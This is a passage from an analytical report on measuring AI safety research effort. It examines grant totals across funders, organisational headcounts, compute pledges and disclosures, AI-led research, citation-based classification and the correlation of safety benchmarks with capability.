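The funder's later figures are much larger. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

| Figure for 2024 | Amount | What it covers |
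|---|---|---|
| Barnes | $28 million | Non-policy AI grants in the public database by October |
| Open Philanthropy's annual review | About $50 million | Technical safety research projects, whole year |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 post | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building, whole year |

The first and last figures differ by $140 million. About $22 million of that (16%) is the difference between Barnes's total and the foundation's own figure for technical research, which comes from missing records and from grants made after he looked. If the foundation had kept up the pace he found, it would have added about $6 million in the last months of the year, which leaves about $16 million in missing records. The other $118 million (84%) comes mostly from differences in what the figures cover.

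This split is approximate because the three categories don't fit neatly inside one another. Barnes included some field-building, for example, so the subtraction may understate how many research grants he missed. But no plausible adjustment would make missing records the main cause.

Barnes's first filter removed two Open Philanthropy grants from spring 2024 because the foundation had filed them under a separate heading for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.4 million for the MATS training programme, and *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach. Whether these grants belong in a count depends on what the count is meant to measure. MATS fellows write a lot of safety papers, but the grant record doesn't show which problems they will choose.

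The broad totals are therefore a poor guide to research on any one problem. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with the funder, puts the funder's technical safety grants for 2025 at more than $150 million. That is less than half of the $351 million, but about three times the previous year's technical figure. Technical research seems to have grown faster than the rest of the portfolio.

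Multi-year grants complicate the comparison further, because the totals count commitments rather than yearly spending. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's progress. These commitments total about $138 million, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly. If a funder starts making longer grants, its commitments will grow faster than its grantees' yearly budgets.

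Missing records have become a bigger problem since Barnes's analysis. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide by a platform that makes and hosts grants, compares Coefficient Giving's announcements with its public lists of grants. As of the November edition, the two lists most relevant to AI safety showed $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. Three announced grants were missing from the database: $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, the grant to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total more than $240 million, so anyone repeating Barnes's analysis in November would have missed nearly half of the money.

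Manifund also points out that the $351 million reported for 2025 is more than the $324 million on the funder's main AI list, even though that list isn't limited to technical work. This is weaker evidence of missing grants, because some of the field-building money may be on the other list, which showed a further $85 million. The MATS grant was similarly under another heading in 2024.

The lists also change after publication. The 2025 total on the second list fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because the funder had changed the date or category of some grants. An analysis of grants should therefore include the data's download date.

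Money from other donors is a more lasting gap in the data. Open Philanthropy's database mostly covered grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and generally left out grants that Open Philanthropy advised other donors to make. These donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors gave more than $200 million in 2025. The share that went to AI safety isn't public.

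### How one grant can change a portfolio

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, announced in July 2026, is its largest ever for AI safety and more than three times what it committed to all technical safety research projects in 2024. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which works on mathematical theory and rigorous experiments in alignment and plans to have AI systems do part of the research.

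The effect of such a grant on a portfolio depends on how the analyst records it. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The announcement gives no end date.

Suppose a funder spends $150 million a year on technical safety, including $15 million (10%) on alignment theory. The funder then makes a grant with Resolution's terms, and the analyst counts the whole grant as theory.

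| How the analyst enters the grant | Theory | Whole portfolio | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | $15 million | $150 million | 10% |
| All $160 million in one year | $175 million | $310 million | 56% |
| Only the certain $108 million, in one year | $123 million | $258 million | 48% |
| $160 million spread over four years | $55 million | $190 million | 29% |

Each of the three entries is defensible, and the results range from 29% to 56%. All three results are probably too high, because Resolution also does experiments and has set aside a small part of the money for grants to other researchers. An analyst should at least show the portfolio with and without a grant this large.

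The shares of all the other problems stay the same in the version without it but fall by up to half in the version with it, although none of those problems has lost any money. A funder who saw only the second version might conclude that interpretability funding had been cut.

The case also shows how fast a portfolio can change. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) acknowledged that all the approaches under discussion might be insufficient to align superintelligent systems, but it listed "new moonshots" for aligning them among the three areas with a high bar for funding. The following year, the same funder made its largest safety grant to Resolution, a group that is trying to align superintelligence. The decision took only six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution may have met the high bar, but even so, an analysis of 2025 grants would have been a bad forecast of 2026.

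Also, $160 million does not necessarily buy three times as much research as $50 million did. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at non-profits and universities, and will spend heavily on computing. Coefficient Giving has encouraged other grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Some of this spending will attract better researchers or let them work faster, but a dollar in 2026 does not fund the same amount of effort as a dollar in 2024.

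### The other funders

Manifund's bulletin covers 13 funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
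| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, which would make the field less dependent on one funder. Much of the fall depends on an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 62%.

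The number of funders also overstates the number of independent donors. Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He was also due to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. These funds use different people to choose grants, so his money may still reach different problems through each, but all three would shrink if he stopped giving.

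Concentrated funding matters for neglected problems because the whole field tends to neglect what a large funder overlooks. The 2025 call for proposals described its 21 research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Applicants can go elsewhere when a funder with a small share of the money overlooks a problem, but they may have no other option when the problem needs $20 million and the funder has most of the money.

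Outsiders cannot tell which problems several of the biggest funders are paying to solve. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme covers biological and cyber defences, AI's effects on young people and the safety of models, so perhaps only a small part of the money will go to safety research. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and publishes few figures. Macroscopic's $100 million includes its giving to animal welfare and other causes.

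In August 2026, Manifund launched a public database called Trace to bring such records together. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders. By November, Trace had reached $3.5 billion, across more than 4,900 grants and 800 funders. The dollar total grew by a quarter in under three months, while the number of grants grew by about a tenth. Some of the increase came from new grants, but a database can also grow because its makers find older grants or revise their estimates, so Trace's growth doesn't measure growth in the field's funding.

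Trace draws on tax filings and recipients' disclosures as well as funders' lists, so it can pick up grants that a funder's database leaves out. Manifund acknowledges that AI does most of the sorting by cause and may get it wrong. Where funders don't report their giving, Trace includes rough estimates, marked as such, which help gauge the size of the field but not how the money is divided among problems. Only 9% of the estimated $47 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given since 2023 appears as separate grants, and the remaining 91% can't be used to tell whether the fund supports, for instance, work on deception.

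Even a complete list of grants would omit the salaries of many university researchers and most of what companies spend on their own research. Grant totals are best for finding problems that depend on philanthropy, such as those that companies have little commercial reason to study. Low grant funding for a problem that companies have good reason to work on, such as adversarial robustness, may only mean that funders think someone else is paying.

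### Money without applicants

Grant databases record only the money funders gave away, so they omit what funders would have given to the right applicant. Some funders have begun to publish lists of work they want to support but can't find anyone to do.

In a forum post in late 2025, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI policy team wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders get no promising applications. Examples included security software to stop thieves from copying AI models, technology for checking whether countries keep to AI treaties, better reporting of AI incidents, and tools for detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems in everyday use.

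The last of these fits Silva and Oduro's finding that very few safety papers draw on systems in real use. A paper count and a funder's experience have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that the gap is real. But most of the list concerns software, institutions and policy work, which might never produce a conference paper, so a funder's list can reveal gaps that a paper count would miss.

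The post distinguishes passive from active grantmaking. In passive grantmaking, staff assess applications and renewals as they arrive. In active grantmaking, they work out what kind of organisation a problem needs, look for someone to found it, and persuade that person to take the money. Active grantmaking can reach problems that nobody has applied to work on, but it takes much more staff time. The post was a job advertisement for recruiters who would look for founders.

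Coefficient Giving expanded the effort in September 2026 with a public call for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and calls top talent the bottleneck. The programme includes talent scouts and a bounty for referring a successful founder. According to Manifund, it offers from $200,000 for an early idea to $200 million or more for an organisation ready to grow. With that much money available, a listed problem is unlikely to go unstudied for lack of funding.

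*Build something important*, Coefficient Giving's accompanying list of proposed projects, is good evidence of which problems one grantmaker has thought about and wants to fund more work on. It is weaker evidence that those problems are neglected, because other people may already be working on them. It is no evidence that an unlisted problem is well covered, because the list leaves out many projects that the funder would support. The lists are also recruiting material, so their writers have a reason to make the gaps sound large.

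Smaller funders have had the opposite experience. Manifund's bulletin reports that grantmaking.ai, a new funding platform, received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 projects got money. A fund for research on corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, had more than 100 applicants for its first round and paid eight of them a total of $132,000.

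These accounts are compatible because the funders want different things. The grantmaking.ai round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which suit one person or a short project, while Coefficient Giving wants people who can start and run organisations. A problem can have a dozen hopeful researchers but nobody able to lead a team of thirty. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and it describes staff time as the main limit on its growth. Some applicants go unfunded because nobody at a large funder has time to assess them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform's launch post, makes this argument about small projects.

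Small grants can also produce the applicants that large funders are looking for. In August 2023, four people who distributed money through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. It grew and later merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund chose this example to raise money for the programme behind those grants, and most small grants surely don't lead to similar results. Still, it suggests that a problem may lack credible applicants now partly because nobody made small grants for it three years ago.

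When a problem gets little money, a funder needs to know who has applied for grants as well as who has received them. A larger budget would help almost at once if twenty good teams had applied and been turned down, but if nobody had applied, it could sit unspent until someone found and trained the people. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call for proposals as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for safety funding. If it published the number of applications and the amounts requested for each of the call's 21 areas, outsiders could tell whether an area lacked money or applicants.

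## Counting researchers and computing power

A count of researchers can include unpublished work and work done without grants, which counts of papers and grants miss. There is no register of AI safety researchers, so analysts usually list the organisations that do safety research and estimate the number of people working on it at each one, in full-time equivalents (FTE).

### A headcount by organisation

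A forum post from September 2025 gives one detailed estimate. Its author used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then went through their websites and LinkedIn profiles by hand. The number for each organisation was an intuitive guess based on who worked there and what they had produced. For large companies, the author used published research agendas and papers, and tried to include only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability.

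The post counts 620 full-time equivalents (FTE) at 68 active technical organisations, and another 489 FTE at 45 organisations that work on governance, policy and advocacy. The technical figure is about twice the author's estimate for 2022, but it counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The author called this a mistake after a reader noticed it. Without the duplicate, the technical total is 580 or 610, depending on which entry is right.

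The author fitted a curve to the numbers of technical researchers and got growth of 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the author counted every organisation as having had its 2025 number of staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 of the field's 50 safety researchers in the 2010 count. If it had only one safety researcher that year, average growth between 2010 and 2025 would be 25% a year instead of 18%. The author agreed that the early figures are too high.

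The headcount is less useful for comparing problems, because each organisation is counted under only one category. All 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic count as interpretability, including anyone there who works on model organisms. All 30 at DeepMind count as miscellaneous, although the company has an interpretability team.

The interpretability total of 122 FTE includes all of Anthropic's 40 and none of DeepMind's 30. If half of each group worked on interpretability, the total would be 117, so the two errors would nearly cancel. Errors are less likely to cancel in a small category. Control has 11 FTE, ten of them at Redwood Research, but the Shallow Review also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute as working on it. If each of those four had five people working on control, the total would be 31.

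Scalable oversight and adversarial robustness have no separate figures. Both fall under "miscellaneous", which contains about a third of the technical staff.

### People the list leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, objected that the post counts only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. Many academics work on safety outside such organisations, some more or less full time. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the center itself had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff rather than the 10 listed in the table.

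The author accepted the main objection, described the figure as a proxy for the size of the field, and considered adding a category for people who split their time. They also asked readers to name missing organisations. The technical table lists one group at a Chinese university, with 10 full-time equivalents (FTE).

The researchers missing from the table could easily outnumber those in it, since only 16% of the 2026 safety papers that the conference tracker's makers checked had a confirmed link to a dedicated safety organisation. The share of effort missing could be less than 84%, because many of the people who wrote the other papers may spend only a few weeks a year on safety. Still, a headcount that omits most of these people is weak evidence that nobody works on a problem.

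Other errors inflate the count. The non-technical table gives 25 FTE to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

Counts of safety staff at companies also depend on which jobs are considered safety work. The headcount lists 15 technical and 10 governance FTE at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough tally across AI companies and concluded that everyone focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her tally reportedly included about 200 people at OpenAI, eight times as many as the headcount. It also reportedly didn't define "safety", so it may include content moderators and policy staff as well as researchers.

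Counting jobs instead of organisations would solve part of the branding problem. To measure the American workforce that builds AI systems, CSET ran a classifier over job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold such jobs. A similar classifier for safety jobs could find researchers at companies that aren't thought of as safety organisations. But employers post jobs they never fill, and doctoral students, who do much of the research at universities, rarely get their places through job postings.

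### Estimates for each agenda

The 2025 Shallow Review lists papers and some of the people involved for each of roughly 70 research agendas, and usually gives a range for the number of full-time equivalents (FTE). One person can appear under several agendas, and Anthropic's researchers can be listed under different ones.

| Agenda | Estimated FTE | Papers and posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models' internal workings | 100–200 | 33 |
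| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Having weaker models supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Debate | No estimate | 6 |

Guaranteed-safe AI had less than a quarter as many papers and posts as control, but it may well have had more people working on it. A funder who looked only at publications would have missed this.

However, the ranges are very wide. The number of people working on control could have risen fivefold, from 8 to 40, and stayed within its range. We also can't work out how productive they are. Their 22 outputs could be more than four each, if there are 5 people, or fewer than one for every two people, if there are 50.

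Eleven agendas have no estimate, but a blank doesn't mean that few people work on the agenda. Both entries for "iterative alignment", which is roughly what this report calls alignment training, are blank. Yet the reviewers estimate in the text that more than 500 FTE work on it "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn raw models into products. That is nearly equal to the headcount found for all of technical safety.

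The low ends of all the ranges add up to about 1,140 FTE, and the high ends to more than 2,800. Even the lower total is almost twice the headcount. The reviewers don't say that they divided each person's time between agendas, so we can't treat these sums as estimates of the whole field. Some of the difference must come from people counted under more than one agenda, and some from academics whom the headcount missed.

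The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. In *Methodology*, they say they used only public information and are therefore "off by some additional unknown factor". They warn that a researcher's absence from the review is not strong evidence about that person's relevance. They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, close to the headcount's 21%, but give no calculation.

### Why trainees are a poor measure of attention

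A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships, such as MATS, that year. A few hundred more were likely to finish fellowships in governance and policy.

The number of research fellows is three to four times the total technical headcount for 2025. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If every programme had the same rate, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, whereas growth of 20% would add about 120. Fellows from shorter and remote programmes are probably less likely to go on to work in the field, and some people do more than one fellowship. Some alumni also join organisations that the headcount doesn't cover.

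Fellows also supply less work than the same number of full-time researchers. If the average fellowship lasts three months, 2,250 fellows provide about 560 FTE of work over a year. Most of them are new to the field and need supervision. If half of the 600 or so people in the headcount acted as mentors, each would have seven or eight fellows a year.

The field has the most trouble finding experienced mentors. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so plenty of people want to do the research. But the interviews with hiring managers described in the review suggest that organisations are short of senior researchers, so they look for recruits who can work with little supervision. A problem studied by thirty fellows and no senior researcher may be getting less useful attention than one studied by three experienced people. The fellows may also move to another topic when their funding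 ends.

A funder would learn more from counting the people who have worked on a problem for at least two years than from counting everyone. None of these estimates includes that number, but a funder could estimate it roughly from the authors' names on successive papers.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Researchers who run experiments on large AI systems also need computing power, or compute, and a headcount doesn't show whether they have it. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team's work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

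Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that share. About six people familiar with the work told him that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused requests for more chips. About 25 people were still on the team when the company disbanded it. They had published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source the shortage stopped them from trying more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

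It was also unclear what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The phrase "secured to date" also made a large difference, because it tied the promise to the amount of compute OpenAI had in 2023.

Suppose that amount was 100 units a year and that OpenAI's compute tripled every year afterwards. That is about as fast as its spending on compute has grown, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The team's share of the company's compute would then have been:

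| Year | OpenAI's compute | Share if the team gets 20 units every year | Share if it gets 20 units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team less than 1% of its compute in the fourth year. A useful pledge would have to specify what total the share is taken from, the period it covers and the kinds of work that count.

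### What companies have disclosed since

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

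This is a better basis for comparison than OpenAI's promise because it measures what the company used and has a stated total and period. But it covers only one week. If a large training run had started that week, safety's share would have fallen even if the safety teams' work hadn't changed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that the share doesn't represent the total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model.

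The percentage also depends on which compute goes into the total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a company's accounts. Research that makes AI more capable takes 64% of the compute, other research takes 4%, filters that look for misuse take another 4%, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. The other research is 4% of all compute but 6% of research compute. If the company also counted its misuse filters as safety, it could report that safety takes 8% of all compute.

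In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is the same percentage as the 2023 pledge, but running a monitor is different from researching a better one. A company could use a lot of compute for monitoring while nobody there studied why monitors fail.

Trends in these shares need similar care. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to an estimate by You. If its research compute grew at the same rate and safety's share stayed at 6%, the safety teams would have four times as much compute after a year. The share would show none of this increase, and a headcount that grew by a fifth would show very little of it.

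### When AI systems do the research

Full-time equivalents (FTE) are a reasonable measure of effort as long as people do most of the work, which is becoming less true at the leading companies. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude models led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. IT之家 puts the February figure at less than 1%. "Leads" means that the AI system does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

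To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them by type, and had Claude investigate how much of each type AI was doing. A separate Claude model then graded the results. Claude models were assessing Anthropic's own use of Claude, and both may have made the same mistakes. The 26% also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much safety research the models lead.

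A simple formula shows what this does to a headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress depends on research labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*. Labour can come from people or AI systems:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI agents quadruple a team's labour while its headcount and compute stay the same, progress roughly doubles, because 4^0.55 is about 2.1. If the team also gets four times the compute, progress quadruples with the same headcount.

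The formula also shows roughly how much a broken promise of compute could slow research. A team that got 2% of a company's compute instead of 20% would have a tenth as much, and 0.1^0.45 is about 0.35, so the same 25 people would make progress at about a third of the speed. However, Greenblatt's model is about making AI systems more capable, and the exponents for safety research may differ. For example, having less compute might barely slow a mathematician working on agent foundations.

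It is also hard to tell how much of a team's extra output comes from AI labour. METR, an outside evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research and development to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

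### What to record instead

A better record would start from individual computing jobs. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all the compute they use, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). For each research job, the log would also show who owns it, which code and data it uses, and which AI agent, if any, started it. Staff would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, and people and AI systems would classify the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

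Dean and Larsen designed this log to verify that companies had slowed their work on more capable AI. To show how much effort a safety problem gets, the log would also have to record which problem each job is meant to help solve. It would have to separate the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments, since an agent might use 50 GPU-hours planning a test that takes 5,000, or the other way round. Somebody would still have to record people's hours, because human supervision may limit how much a team with plenty of agents can do.

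Their categories would also need changing. Any job that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it makes AI safer too. That is sensible for checking a slowdown, but it would wrongly count much of alignment training as capabilities research. A company's non-capabilities total could therefore be far below its real safety effort.

The published reports would reveal little about small topics. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A topic with 0.5% of that compute would have a 14% chance of appearing in any one report. Topics that need mostly human thought would hardly ever appear, so the reports would have the same bias towards experiments that use a lot of compute as Anthropic's 6% figure.

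Companies might also have reasons to misclassify jobs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of compute for safety research that outsiders can inspect. A company short of its minimum could try to relabel ordinary research as safety. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example.

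## Telling work on a problem from mention of it

To count the papers, grants, staff and computing power devoted to a problem, someone has to decide which work belongs to it. Sometimes the only evidence is that the authors mention the problem. A paper on making chatbots follow instructions, for example, may open with a paragraph about supervising superhuman systems and never return to the subject. Reading the papers is the surest way to tell, but it is slow, and two readers may disagree about what counts as work on the problem. Researchers have therefore developed more systematic tests, each of which can fail in a different way.

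### How central the problem is

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the post that introduced the conference tracker, reports that the tracker's language model sorted papers by topic and also scored each of the 2,328 safety papers on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. Scores like these let an analyst count only the papers above a chosen level and check whether a trend still holds. The post gives totals by topic and year but not by score, so its headline figures count papers on the edge of safety research the same as those at its centre.

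The choice of cut-off can change the count a lot. Silva and Oduro used a simpler version of the same idea, and removing papers in which safety was only a side note reduced their total by almost a third.

A high score for safety in general doesn't show that a paper works on a particular problem. A paper on red-teaming could deserve the top score but mention scalable oversight only in its last sentence. To study one problem, an analyst would have to rewrite the question, for example to ask how much each paper focuses on supervising work that people cannot check.

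The tracker's makers wanted a second score for relevance to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). They left it out after finding that language models judge this poorly and that even people's judgements can conflict. The count may therefore include papers on narrow topics with only a vague connection to realistic risks.

Relevance is harder to score than centrality because it depends on how a catastrophe would happen, which a reader can't determine from an abstract. Almost any AI paper would help in some imaginable scenario. People who expect deceptive systems to cause the catastrophe will rate a paper on lie detection more highly than people who expect terrorists to misuse obedient ones. Better instructions might make a model's scores more consistent, but they wouldn't resolve that disagreement. An analyst could at least specify the scenario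 first and then ask whether each paper bears on it.

Other attempts to have a model judge quality have raised similar doubts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports Claude's scores for the novelty and applicability of nearly 4,000 papers, but advises readers not to put much stock in them. It also describes most of the papers as not substantive, but this was a newcomer's impression rather than a result of the scoring.

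### What a paper does with the work it cites

The same project started with about 350 safety papers and found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as safety papers. Some of the remaining 5,000 may be borderline, but citing three safety papers is evidently weak evidence that somebody does safety research.

In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan distinguished substantive citations, which the new work needs, from perfunctory ones, which merely acknowledge that others have written on the subject. A citation is substantive if, for instance, the new work uses the earlier paper's method or data or tests its claim. One way to check is to ask whether the researchers could have done the same work if the earlier paper had never existed.

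The two physicists later tested whether their classification was reproducible and applied it to several specialties of theoretical physics. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, reported differences between specialties and between regions. The share of perfunctory citations may therefore also differ between parts of AI safety.

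Take the invented problem of safety training that wears off when an AI system runs unattended for months. Suppose 100 papers cite the one that first described it, and a reader sorts them by the most that each does with it:

| What the citing paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Names the problem in its introduction or conclusion | 61 |
| Lists the original paper among related work | 27 |
| Uses its definition, data or test | 8 |
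| Tests its claim or a possible remedy | 4 |

A problem can appear to have attracted 100 papers because that many cite the original work on it, even if only 12 of them use or test that work. If another 100 papers cite the work the following year and three of those use or test it, citations will have doubled while the number of papers using or testing the work will have grown by a quarter.

The citation list would also miss any team that studies the same problem under another name without having heard of the original paper.

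Sorting citations by hand is slow for a large literature, and computer scientists have been trying to automate it for two decades. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) cites a classifier from 2006 alongside new ones based on language models. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) reports that fairly small open models can do the task reasonably well from instructions and examples, and that a little extra training improves them significantly.

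*Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes a typical set-up. A language model receives the sentence containing the citation, the surrounding sentences, the section heading and the citing paper's title, then labels the citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Its labels agreed with the majority label of three human annotators with a kappa of 0.60, which is well above chance but far from perfect.

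These labels don't fully separate work from mention. A citation counts as supporting if the earlier paper has evidence or findings that agree with the new paper's claims. Someone could cite a famous paper for the claim that oversight will get harder, then study something else, and the citation could still be labeled "supporting". To measure work, an analyst should instead use labels such as "mentions", "uses" and "tests".

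When few citations are substantive, a classifier's mistakes can also outnumber its correct finds, as in counts of small research areas. With only 100 papers, reading every passage makes more sense than using a classifier.

### Whether a benchmark measures the problem

Researchers can work hard on a problem and still measure something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks have construct validity or whether their scores mostly reflect how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

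Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and combined each model's 12 results into one capability score. A standard technique, principal component analysis, chose the weights so that the combined score captured as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71%.
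3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

The last step used Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The correlation is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for reversed ones. If the top two of five models swap places and the bottom two do too, the squared differences in rank sum to 4 and the correlation is 80%.

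| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight, with questions on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight, with hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
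| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks had high correlations. Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40% low and noted that capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. That comparison slightly favors their argument, because a combined score is less noisy than any single test. If the combined score explains 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark must correlate with it at about 84% (the square root of 0.71). Several safety benchmarks come close to 84%, so the main finding holds.

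Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged ways of making models more capable, but the correlations alone don't show this. GPQA's questions were written for experiments in which people try to get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. The 78% figure comes from models answering the questions by themselves, so it doesn't measure whether people end up with the right answers. A paper that reports an improvement in people's accuracy is studying oversight, while one that reports only a better model score may not be.

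The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, whereas another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. For example, two models that always give 60% and 90% confidence, and are right exactly that often, both have a calibration error of zero. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), so the second seems better calibrated though it is only more accurate.

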